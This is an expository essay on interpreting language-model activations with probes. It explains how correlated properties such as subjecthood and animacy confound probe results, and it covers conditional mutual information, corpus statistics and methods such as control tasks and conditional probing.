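A unit can carry information about a property that the downstream system doesn't use at all. Suppose the system takes the single unit with the value 2a + b and only checks whether that value exceeds 1.5, choosing "are" if it does and "is" otherwise. The unit carries a full bit about sentiment, which a small non-linear probe would read perfectly, but switching the sentiment value b between 0 and 1 would never change the verb.

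## How does this differ from two properties that are correlated in the data?

Grammatical number and sentiment were independent in the examples so far, so a unit could carry information about both only if the network encoded both. Many other pairs are correlated. For example, the subject of an English verb is usually animate (a person or an animal), while the object is often a thing. If a unit's value depends only on whether a noun is a subject, it will also carry some information about whether the noun is animate, even if the network never computes animacy.

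Harding warns against confusing a correlation between two properties with one vehicle having several contents. She takes the point about correlation from Feder and colleagues, who retrain language models to remove information about a chosen property. Two properties Z₁ and Z₂ are correlated in a task when their mutual information, I(Z₁;Z₂), is greater than 0. This depends only on the inputs and their labels, whereas whether the properties share a vehicle depends on how the network encodes them.

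The correlation between two properties in the data can change while the network's encoding of them stays the same, and vice versa. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) studied product reviews in which 66% of the negative ones and 68% of the positive ones use the first person, so first-person wording and sentiment share only about 0.0003 bits of information. By choosing which reviews to sample, Klein made first-person wording go with negative sentiment 90% of the time, which raised the shared information to 0.53 bits. The language models stayed fixed, so each review still produced the same activations. Conversely, a network could switch from encoding number and sentiment in two units to using one unit for both, without making the two properties any more correlated in the sentences.

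### Four cases

So there are four possible cases. In the table, a vehicle can be any part of a network, such as a unit, a layer or an attention head (a component that sets how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words).

| | Same vehicle | Different vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated** | Whether a noun is a subject or an object, and whether it is animate, in the noun's activation vector | Which noun is the grammatical subject, in a layer's hidden units, and which noun names the one who acts, in an attention head |
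| **Uncorrelated** | Subject number and sentiment, in one unit with the value 2a + b | Subject number and sentiment, in a unit each |

Both cells in the bottom row have the same two properties, and only the network's code differs. The top row comes from studies of real models, and the evidence for it is less clear.

*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021) trained classifiers on noun vectors from multilingual BERT to distinguish the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects in 24 languages. In the best layers, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate for most languages. But among nouns with the same grammatical role, being animate raised the probability of the label "subject" by 16%. This suggests that grammatical role and animacy overlap in the vectors, though some of the effect may come from the classifiers, which learned from sentences where subjects tend to be animate.

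The grammatical subject usually names the one who acts, but in "the tiger was punched by the panther" it doesn't. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used sentences like this to separate the two properties in four language models. The hidden units mainly reflected syntax. Linear classifiers trained on these units to detect whether two sentences had the same participants in the same roles were mostly less than 60% accurate (chance is 50%). A classifier trained on the attention weights of a single BERT head was 79% accurate. So the two properties seem to have at least partly different vehicles in BERT, although the hidden units might encode who did what in a way that linear classifiers can't detect.

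Correlation can still influence how a network arranges its vehicles during training. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes small networks that learned to store which words occur in passages of internet text, using fewer dimensions than there were words. The networks arranged the words' directions according to which words tend to occur together. When one word is present, it raises the reading for the words that tend to occur with it, and this interference helps because those words are probably present too. A correlation in the training data may therefore help explain why two properties have overlapping directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions will overlap.

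### Two properties that agree 90% of the time

Suppose a task has 1,000 nouns. Half are subjects and half are objects, half are animate and half are inanimate, and the two properties agree for 90% of the nouns:

| | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | 450 | 50 |
| **Object** | 50 | 450 |

Both nouns in "The boy threw the rock" fit the pattern, and both nouns in "The rock hit the boy" are exceptions.

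Let Z₁ be subjecthood (whether the noun is a subject) and let Z₂ be animacy. Our uncertainty about animacy starts at 1 bit. Once we know that a noun is a subject, the probability that it is animate is 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Learning that it is an object leaves the same amount. So the two properties share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is the same calculation as for the lamp that shows the right colour nine times in ten, with subjecthood in place of the lamp.

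Now suppose a unit has the value h = 1 for every subject and h = 0 for every object, and nothing else affects it. It carries 1 bit about subjecthood and 0.531 bits about animacy, since knowing h is the same as knowing Z₁. A probe for animacy can give "animate" a probability of 0.9 when h is 1 and 0.1 when h is 0. It will be right 90% of the time, and will do equally well on new nouns if they follow the same pattern. A researcher who saw only the probe's score might conclude that the unit encodes animacy.

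### Conditional mutual information

To find out whether the unit carries anything about animacy beyond what follows from subjecthood, we can calculate the conditional mutual information:

I(Z₂;h|Z₁) = H(Z₂|Z₁) − H(Z₂|Z₁,h)

The conditional mutual information is the uncertainty about animacy that remains when we know only subjecthood, minus what remains when we also know the activations. We can also calculate it by finding the mutual information between animacy and the activations separately for subjects and for objects, then taking the average. Our unit is always 1 for subjects and always 0 for objects, so it carries no information about animacy within either group, and the conditional mutual information is zero.

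Other units give different results on the same 1,000 nouns:

| What the unit's value depends on | Bits about animacy | Bits about animacy, given subjecthood | Bits about subjecthood, given animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjecthood | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Animacy, with random errors for 10% of nouns | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Animacy | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Both, as 2a + b | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Whether the noun fits the pattern | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

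The subjecthood unit and the error-prone animacy unit carry the same amount of information about animacy, so the best possible probes for animacy would have the same loss on both. Conditioning on subjecthood distinguishes the two units. We also need the last column, which conditions on animacy, to distinguish a unit that encodes only animacy from one that encodes both properties.

The unit in the bottom row is 1 for animate subjects and inanimate objects, and 0 for inanimate subjects and animate objects. On its own, it gives no information about animacy, because it is 1 for 90% of animate nouns and 90% of inanimate nouns. But anyone who also knows whether the noun is a subject can determine whether it is animate. Conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a vehicle adds about one property when the other is already known, can therefore be larger than ordinary mutual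 information, and researchers need both quantities to interpret a unit.

Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) recommend this test in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* for recordings of brain activity, where the features of a natural stimulus are often highly correlated. They simulated two correlated features and two responses. The first response, which was the first feature plus noise, had 0.14 bits of mutual information with the second feature, but the conditional mutual information given the first feature was zero. For the second response, which was the sum of both features plus noise, the conditional mutual information was 0.11 bits. Partial correlation, a more familiar statistic, serves the same purpose but removes only the linear effects of the other feature.

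A simple way to apply the idea with probes is to hold one property fixed. In a neuroscience study, *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex anticipates choices and integrates prior with current information*, the researchers decoded an upcoming choice from populations of neurons, separately for each value of a correlated variable, and averaged the results. For our nouns, we would train one animacy probe on the subjects and another on the objects. Accuracy can be misleading here, because a probe trained only on subjects can be right 90% of the time by always outputting "animate", without using the activations. The researcher therefore has to compare the probe's accuracy with that of a constant guess.

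The test is informative about a whole layer only if we restrict the decoder. If a layer's activations determine the input, as they do in transformer language models, they also determine both properties, so I(Z₂;h|Z₁) equals its maximum, H(Z₂|Z₁), for every pair of properties.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing two probes from the same restricted family. One probe receives only a baseline, such as a vector that identifies the word without its context. The other receives the baseline and the activations. The difference in their performance estimates how much usable information the activations add. In our example, the baseline could be the label "subject" or "object".

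Researchers had previously trained one probe on the baseline and another on the activations alone, and subtracted the scores. That method lowers a layer's score when the layer lacks information that the baseline already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues compared the methods on ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers. With subtraction, the advantage over the baseline in predicting parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the information that seemed to be lost between the layers was therefore already available from the word itself.

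Conditioning on subjecthood rules out only subjecthood as an explanation for a unit's information about animacy. A unit that detects personal names would still carry that information among subjects and among objects, because names usually refer to people. To rule out names as the explanation, we would have to condition on them as well.

The test also depends entirely on the exceptions, which make up 100 of our 1,000 nouns. If the properties agreed for 99% of nouns, there would be only 10 exceptions, and no unit could carry more than 0.08 bits about animacy beyond what subjecthood gives. If the properties always agreed, the conditional mutual information would be zero for every vehicle, whatever it encoded.

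### How much information must leak

The subjecthood unit carries information about animacy without encoding it separately. We can work out how much of this leakage is unavoidable. Suppose we have the activations h and want to know Z₂. We could first use h to work out Z₁ and then use Z₁ to guess Z₂. Our remaining uncertainty can't be more than the uncertainty from these two steps added together. The proof has three parts:

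1. H(Z₂|h) ≤ H(Z₁,Z₂|h), because we can't be more uncertain about one property than about the pair.
2. H(Z₁,Z₂|h) = H(Z₁|h) + H(Z₂|Z₁,h), by the chain rule for entropy.
3. H(Z₂|Z₁,h) ≤ H(Z₂|Z₁), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.

Together these give H(Z₂|h) ≤ H(Z₁|h) + H(Z₂|Z₁). Subtracting each side from H(Z₂) turns this into I(Z₂;h) ≥ I(Z₁;Z₂) − H(Z₁|h). Since H(Z₁|h) is H(Z₁) − I(Z₁;h), we get:

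I(Z₂;h) ≥ I(Z₁;h) + I(Z₁;Z₂) − H(Z₁)

A vehicle that carries the full bit about subjecthood must carry at least 1 + 0.531 − 1 = 0.531 bits about animacy. One that carries 0.8 bits about subjecthood must carry at least 0.331 bits about animacy. If it carries less than 0.469 bits about subjecthood, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the vehicle carries any information about animacy.

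A unit can carry a little information about subjecthood and none about animacy. Suppose its value is 1 for the 50 inanimate subjects and 50 of the animate ones, −1 for the 50 animate objects and 50 of the inanimate ones, and 0 for the other 800 nouns. A value of 1 or −1 determines whether the noun is a subject, while 0 leaves both answers equally likely, so the unit carries 0.2 bits about subjecthood. Exactly half of the nouns at each value are animate, so it carries no information about animacy. But this code is contrived, and a network would have to distinguish animate from inanimate nouns to produce it.

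The amount of leakage depends on how strong the correlation is. If two evenly split properties agree 70% of the time, a vehicle with complete information about one must carry at least 0.12 bits about the other. At 99% agreement, it must carry at least 0.92 bits. Real correlations can be much weaker than in our example. In Klein's reviews, 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive reviews contain a negation such as "not" or "never". If half of the reviews are negative, a vehicle with complete information about whether a review contains a negation could carry as little as about 0.09 bits about sentiment.

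Harding's claim that correlated properties can have different vehicles is about content, which on her account requires more than information. A network could devote one unit to subjecthood and another to animacy. Each unit would still carry 0.53 bits about the other unit's property, but the two contents could have separate vehicles.

### Why information is not enough

Leakage makes Harding's information criterion easy to meet, because in practice the criterion requires only a successful probe. The subjecthood unit meets it for animacy at any loss threshold above 0.47 bits. A stricter threshold would exclude this unit, but it would also exclude the error-prone animacy unit, whose lowest possible loss is the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a similar case, in which a probe for parts of speech succeeds by detecting word frequency.

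Testing the probe on new inputs doesn't solve the problem. Harding notes that a successful probe has to generalise, which helps rule out coincidences. But the link between subjects and animacy will hold in most new English text, so a probe that relies on it will generalise well.

Requiring conditional information instead would exclude the subjecthood unit, but a researcher would have to think of every correlated property that might explain the result. This requirement also wouldn't show what the network does with the information, because mutual information, conditional or not, depends only on the inputs and the activations.

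Suppose a vector has one unit for subjecthood and one for animacy. Two downstream systems use it to choose between "who" and "which" after a noun, as in "the boy who" and "the rock which". One system reads the animacy unit and is always right. The other reads the subjecthood unit and is right 90% of the time. Both systems receive the same vectors, so any measure of the information in those vectors is the same for both. The systems disagree only on exceptions such as the boy in "The rock hit the boy", where the system that reads subjecthood chooses "which".

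Harding's use criterion distinguishes the two systems. It requires an intervention that makes the vector less informative about animacy, without changing its information about other properties, and makes the output worse in the expected way. Setting the animacy unit to a value halfway between "animate" and "inanimate" would make the first system worse at choosing between "who" and "which", but wouldn't affect the second. Observation can't replace this intervention, even with good statistical controls. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes a method that predicts activations from several properties at once to separate their contributions, but acknowledges that the method "remains observational and not interventional".

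If the vector contained only the subjecthood unit, the intervention would be impossible, because any change that made the unit less informative about animacy would also make it less informative about subjecthood. Harding accepts that when researchers can't control for one property while changing another, there may sometimes be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

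## Which semantic and syntactic properties go together in real language, and which do not?

Separating subjecthood from animacy depends on the exceptions, and the example of 1,000 nouns with 10% exceptions was made up. Linguists have measured how closely grammar and meaning are linked in corpora (collections of real sentences), and the results vary widely across corpora and languages.

### What makes a property syntactic or semantic

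Syntactic properties concern how words fit together in a sentence, and semantic properties concern what the words mean. One informal way to tell them apart is to replace the content words with nonsense and keep the word order, endings and small words such as "the". In "The blicks were zorping a dax", "the blicks" is still the subject and still plural, so subjecthood and grammatical number are syntactic. A reader can't tell whether blicks are alive or whether zorping is pleasant, so animacy and sentiment are semantic.

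Another test is paraphrase. "The cat chased the lawyer" and "The lawyer was chased by the cat" describe the same event. The cat is the agent (the one who acts) in both sentences but the subject only in the first, so agency is semantic and subjecthood is syntactic. The nonsense test is less clear for agency. Readers will probably assume that the blicks do the zorping, but only because subjects are so often agents.

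Linguists disagree about whether being a subject depends on meaning. In the generative tradition, which Noam Chomsky founded, a phrase is a subject because of its place in the structure of the sentence, whatever it means. Functionalists explain grammar by what speakers use it for, and some treat subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the two views differ on passives. In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is a subject on a purely syntactic analysis, but an analysis based on meaning would tend to group the lawyer with objects.

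Linguists disagree about what counts as a subject in some languages. Bernard Comrie uses two sentences from Chukchi, a language spoken in Siberia, to show why. The word for "I" has one case form in "I came" and another in "I saw thee". In the second sentence, "thee" has the case form that "I" had in the first. Until linguists agree on what counts as a subject in such languages, there is no single answer to how often Chukchi subjects are agents. Linguists also dispute how to classify the distinction between mass nouns such as "water" and count nouns such as "chair". Pelletier, in *Mass Terms*, lists among the traditional problems whether it is syntactic, semantic or something else.

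These disputes affect the measurements because defining "subject" partly by agency guarantees some of the correlation between the two. A corpus figure is therefore informative only if the definition leaves out both agency and animacy.

### Subjects, agents and animate nouns

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses*, extracted the subject, verb and object from real English sentences and classified each noun as animate or inanimate:

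| | Animate object | Inanimate object |
|---|---|---|
| **Animate subject** | 88 (Petrarch meets Laura) | 436 (guys cooked food) |
| **Inanimate subject** | 48 (shops have owners) | 518 (camera requires reboot) |

In these 1,090 clauses, 48% of the subjects and 12% of the objects are animate. The mutual information between a noun's role and its animacy is therefore 0.11 bits, far less than the 0.53 bits in the imaginary example. But the researchers left out every clause with a pronoun as its subject or object, which removed 85% of the transitive clauses in their initial sample. Subjects such as "I", "we" and "she" nearly always refer to people, so the link is presumably stronger in English as a whole.

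If we keep only the 484 of these clauses that have one animate and one inanimate noun, the animate noun is the subject in 90% of them, and the mutual information rises to a much higher 0.53 bits. The correlation can therefore depend on which sentences we select, even when the language and the definitions of "subject" and "animate" stay the same.

The link can be stronger still in some samples. Haig and Schnell (2016), in *The discourse basis of ergativity revisited*, cite recordings of Sakapultek, a Mayan language, in which 100% of transitive subjects but only 10% of objects were human. If subjects and objects are equally common, knowing whether a referent is human gives about 0.76 bits of information about its grammatical role. However, the Sakapultek speakers were all retelling the same story and used few different verbs. In narratives from five other languages, which had a wider range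 of verbs, the share of human objects was generally higher, up to 35%. Haig and Schnell suggest that the verbs may explain the difference, in which case the Sakapultek figure reflects the story as well as the language.

Agency is harder to measure than animacy, because someone has to decide who or what is acting. Mahowald and colleagues approached it by showing people a verb and two nouns in random order, such as "chewed bone dog", and asking which noun was doing the action. English speakers chose the grammatical subject about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers did so about 87% of the time with Russian words. A neural network that received only word vectors had a median accuracy of 87% across collections of text in 30 languages. (For languages that mark case on nouns, the network could also use the endings.)

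Guesses that are right 89% of the time carry at least 0.5 bits about which noun was the subject, so the three words must carry at least that much. The experiment measures how well the meanings of the words predict which noun is the subject, not how often subjects are agents. The researchers counted the subject as the right answer in every clause, including "camera requires reboot", in which the camera hardly does anything.

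The link between subjects and agents also depends on the language. English allows sentences like "The tent sleeps four", whose subject isn't an agent. According to Mahowald and colleagues, non-agentive subjects may sound unnatural in German or Russian. Haig, Schnell and Schiborr compare recordings of 15 languages in *Universals of reference in discourse and grammar* and note that only English makes very widespread use of passives.

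### Part of speech and word identity

We can usually tell a word's part of speech from the word itself. "The" is always a determiner, but "waltzes" is a noun in "John danced waltzes" and a verb in "She waltzes on Fridays". If a word is a noun in 80% of its uses and a verb in the rest, knowing the word leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech.

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.22 bits, which is a rough estimate of how much uncertainty the word alone leaves in English as a whole. The figure will differ in other languages. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) notes in a footnote that English uses "fish" for both the animal and the activity, while Mandarin has two unrelated words.

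### Grammatical number and plurality in meaning

A noun's grammatical number usually matches how many things it refers to, but there are exceptions. In "The scissors are blunt", the subject is grammatically plural but can refer to a single tool. "Furniture" in "The furniture is old" is grammatically singular but can refer to several pieces. "Footwear" and "shoes" can refer to the same objects, but they take different verb forms, as in "the footwear is wet" and "the shoes are wet". The French word for furniture, *meubles*, is an ordinary plural.

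Kulkarni, Rothstein and Treves (2013), in *A Statistical Investigation into the Cross-Linguistic Distribution of Mass and Count Nouns*, measured a closely related link, between whether speakers can count with a noun and what kind of thing it refers to. Native speakers of six languages answered questions about the grammar of 1,434 nouns, such as whether each could follow a numeral. Other informants answered questions about meaning, such as whether the thing could be mixed together indistinguishably, as butter can and a man can't. These two questions were among the most closely related in the study. For the 784 concrete nouns in English, the answers were:

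| | Can follow a numeral | Can't follow a numeral |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixable** | 29 | 26 |
| **Not mixable** | 668 | 61 |

The rule "mixable things can't be counted, and everything else can" is right for 694 nouns, or 89%. This doesn't show a strong correlation, because the rule "every noun can follow a numeral" ignores meaning and is right for 697. The mutual information between mixability and countability is only 0.046 bits, 13% of the maximum possible with these proportions. It ranged from 5% of the maximum in Marathi to 22% in Armenian.

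Disagreement between informants may have lowered these figures. A single speaker supplied all the English grammatical judgments, and the people who judged the meanings often disagreed, though mostly about abstract nouns. But grammar also varies between languages. Knowing whether a concrete noun can follow a numeral in one language provides at most a third of the possible information about whether its translation can do so in another.

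### Grammatical gender and meaning

In many languages every noun has a grammatical gender, which affects the form of words such as "the". In nouns for people, gender mostly matches the person's sex, with exceptions such as the German *Mädchen* ("girl"), which is neuter. In nouns for things, gender looks arbitrary. In Spanish, for example, *casa* ("house") is feminine and *papel* ("paper") is masculine.

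*Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* tests whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is arbitrary, using nouns from 18 languages. The researchers represented meanings with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur. Spanish embeddings would not have worked, because masculine nouns tend to follow *el* and feminine ones *la*, so the embeddings would reflect gender as well as meaning. The researchers therefore used the embedding of each noun's counterpart in English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin or Turkish, where such nouns have no gender.

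The researchers paired each of 18 gendered languages with each of five genderless ones, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they used three-quarters of the nouns to find the weighted sum of the embedding's 50 numbers that correlated best with a weighted sum of the genders, then measured the correlation on the remaining quarter. To see how often a correlation as high would arise by chance, they shuffled the genders among the training nouns 100,000 times and repeated the analysis each time.

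The correlation was statistically significant for 55 of the 90 pairings. The abstract reports a link in all 18 languages, but the results section reports none for Slovak, Croatian or Ukrainian, whichever genderless language supplied the embeddings. The researchers suspect that they had too few nouns. This is plausible for Croatian, which had fewer than 500 in each pairing, but less so for Ukrainian, which had more than 900. Even a weak correlation can be significant in a large sample, such as the 6,257 nouns for French with English. I think the study shows that the gender of things isn't completely arbitrary in most of these languages, but a speaker would still have to memorise it.

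In English there is no such correlation to measure, because "house" and "paper" have no gender.

### Pairs that are roughly independent

Subject number and sentiment should be close to independent in most text. "The room was lovely", "The room was filthy", "The rooms were lovely" and "The rooms were filthy" are all ordinary sentences, and being plural doesn't make a thing better or worse. In Klein's product reviews, before any selection, first-person wording and sentiment were also almost independent.

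To check whether two properties are dependent, we can label a sample of sentences for both, count the combinations and calculate the mutual information. The result will almost never be exactly zero, because small differences arise by chance. Suppose 30 of 300 positive sentences and 36 of 300 negative ones have plural subjects. The mutual information is 0.0007 bits. Shuffling the sentiment labels at random removes any real link, and the average over many shuffles is about 0.0012 bits. The original figure is below this average, so the sample gives no reason to think the properties are dependent. Kulkarni and colleagues used shuffling too, subtracting the average of 50 shuffles from each of their estimates.

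We should also check how evenly the labels are split, because two properties may have low mutual information just because one label is rare. In the Italian texts that *Centering in Italian* analyses, only 60 of 630 subjects are plural, so the entropy of subject number is 0.45 bits, and subject number can't share more information than that with any other property.

Tense and topic are a less secure example, because how strongly they are correlated depends on the corpus. A sentence about football or banking can be in any tense, so the two may be nearly independent in ordinary news reports. But suppose half of the sentences come from match reports, 90% of them in the past tense, and half from weather forecasts, 10% of them in the past tense. Topic and tense then have 0.53 bits of mutual information. Replacing the forecasts with accounts of last winter's storms would remove most of that correlation.

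### Sentences that break the correlations

The links between subjecthood, agency and animacy are easiest to separate with four versions of one sentence:

| Sentence | Subject | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chewed the bone | dog | dog |
| The bone was chewed by the dog | bone | dog |
| The bone chewed the dog | bone | bone |
| The dog was chewed by the bone | dog | bone |

If a corpus contained only "The dog chewed the bone" and "The bone was chewed by the dog", in equal numbers, subjecthood would be independent of both agency and animacy. But agency and animacy would be perfectly correlated, because the agent would always be the dog, the only animate noun. Removing that correlation requires odd sentences like "The bone chewed the dog", an example from Mahowald and colleagues. If the corpus also contained that sentence and its passive, with all four sentences in equal numbers, no two of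 the three properties would share any information.

Grammatical sentences usually make sense, but Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and doesn't. It also gives "sleep" an inanimate subject. "Dog bone chew" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is easy to work out. In "The blicks were zorping a dax", the endings and word order show that "blicks" is a noun, even though the word is unfamiliar. Researchers use nonsense words to test probes because they separate part of speech from familiar words in this way. Such words don't make animacy independent of subjecthood, however, because blicks have no known animacy.

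The most useful exceptions are rare in natural text. Only 48 of the 1,090 English clauses, about 4%, have an inanimate subject and an animate object, and these are the clauses in which people most often guessed the agent wrong. To remove the correlation from the 484 clauses with one animate and one inanimate noun, we would have to add 388 more like "shops have owners". Rewriting a random half of the clauses in the passive would also work, except that some verbs don't allow it, so "shops have owners" can't become "owners are had by shops".

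## Can a probe tell an encoded property from one that merely correlates with it?

Correlated properties usually occur together in natural text, so a probe loses little accuracy by relying on the wrong one. For example, a part-of-speech probe can often succeed just by detecting which word a vector came from. In *Beyond Decodability*, a linear classifier got 63% of parts of speech right using only word vectors that stay the same in every sentence.

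A probe can also rely partly on a correlated property when the layer encodes the target property. This is harder to notice because the probe's accuracy is high and the conclusion that the layer encodes the target property is true.

### How a correlation tilts a probe

Take the 1,000 nouns again, where subjecthood and animacy agree 90% of the time. Let Z₁ be 1 for subjects and −1 for objects, and let Z₂ be 1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones. The correlation between them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a layer stores each property on its own axis, with independent random noise of variance 1:

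x₁ = Z₁ + noise

x₂ = Z₂ + noise

We want the weights for which w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ comes closest to Z₁, in average squared error. Each axis has a variance of 2, half from the property and half from the noise, and the covariance between the axes is 0.8. The covariance with Z₁ is 1 for the first axis and 0.8 for the second. The best weights therefore satisfy:

2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1

0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8

The solution is w₁ = 0.405 and w₂ = 0.238. The layer keeps the two properties on separate axes, but the best linear probe for subjecthood still puts more than a third of its weight on the animacy axis, because x₁ is noisy and animacy also helps predict subjecthood. If the noise variance were 0.01, w₂ would fall to 0.02.

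The probe's accuracy depends on which nouns we test it on:

| What the probe for subjecthood uses | All nouns | Nouns that fit the pattern | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes, with the best weights | 89% | 91% | 64% |
| The subjecthood axis only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| The animacy axis only | 77% | 84% | 16% |

Using both axes raises the overall accuracy but lowers the accuracy on exceptions, so a researcher who picked the probe with the best overall score would pick the tilted one. The bottom row also shows the best a probe could do if the layer didn't encode subjecthood at all, and 77% might still look like a success.

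In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem in the same set-up. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours directions where the activations vary a lot, because a small weight is enough there. If the layer stored animacy on a larger scale than subjecthood, the penalty would push the probe further towards animacy. Whitening removes this bias by transforming the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, it raised accuracy for the worst-classified group by 13.5 percentage points. On a language task with BERT, where negation words were the misleading cue, it made no significant difference.

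Whitening doesn't remove the tilt caused by the correlation itself. With our numbers, Holstege and colleagues' formula for a probe trained on whitened data gives weights of 0.405 and 0.238, the same as before.

### Control tasks

An early remedy addressed a different worry, that a probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might get the label for adverbs, and would keep it in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

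| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large non-linear probe is nearly as accurate on random ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that the layer organises words by part of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

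Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two contextual layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy advantage may come from easier access to word identity.

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, so it can't detect whether the probe relies on a correlated property. The probe with weights of 0.405 and 0.238 has far too few weights to memorise random labels for 1,000 nouns. If the control task used two labels, the probe would be right about half the time on it and 89% of the time on subjecthood. Its selectivity would be almost 39 points, even though it relies on animacy.

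Selectivity can also be misleading about the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. I think this is right, because a layer that makes word identity easy to read will help any probe with a task that depends on word identity.

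Researchers have since adapted control tasks to rule out a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that a probe trained on them can exploit only position. Position can't explain all of the success of probes trained on the real labels, because they did better than these controls in all 50 comparisons. The average gap was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

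### Giving the probe the correlated property

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, gives the probe the correlated property and measures how much the activations improve its predictions. In our example, a probe that receives only the animacy label can predict subjecthood with 90% accuracy. Adding the activations raises accuracy to 93%, whereas it would stay at 90% if the layer stored only animacy. The best linear combination now gives the animacy axis a weight of zero, because that axis is only a noisy copy of the label the probe already has.

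The three-point gain is much better evidence than the 89% accuracy that the layer encodes subjecthood. Hewitt and colleagues measure such gains in bits of usable information rather than accuracy.

The results for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, resemble those for ELMo. Information about parts of speech seems to fade in the later layers, but the portion of it that depends on context lasts into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the pattern across layers.

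### Replacing words with nonsense

Another approach removes the correlated property from the test sentences. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) did this for probes that recover a sentence's structure, which linguists often describe as a tree of links between words. In "The dog chewed the bone", "chewed" links to "dog" and "bone", and each noun links to its own "the". A structural probe transforms the word vectors linearly so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links on the path between them, which is two for "dog" and "bone". An algorithm then builds the tree that connects the closest words.

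Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary English sentences. They then replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences with invented words that had the same endings. The correct syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that used only syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

All the probes did worse on nonsense. For a probe scored by the share of links it finds, the average drop across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa was 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only context-free word vectors and word positions.

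The structural probe, scored by how well its distances correlate with the true ones, lost more of its advantage. One baseline ignores the words and guesses the most typical tree for a sentence of the same length. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour. Even this simple rule finds three of the four links in "The dog chewed the bone", missing only the one between "chewed" and "bone".

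These drops show that the probes had been using meaning. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress, the drops don't show that the models lack syntax. Our example illustrates why. Suppose we test the tilted probe on nouns like "blick", whose animacy is unknown, so the animacy axis contains only noise. The probe's accuracy falls from 89% to 81%, although the subjecthood axis is as informative as before. A new probe trained on such nouns would ignore the animacy axis and reach 84%. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to train probes on nonsense too, but they didn't have enough invented words.

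### Word distance as a misleading cue

Syntactic structure correlates with the distance between words as well as with meaning, since linked words tend to be close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes, and a variant that also predicts the type and direction of each link, on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT. They tested the probes on artificial sentences that varied one factor at a time.

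To vary distance, they put adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the link between subject and verb by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", which produced the wrong tree. The probes made this mistake more often when the two nouns had the same grammatical number.

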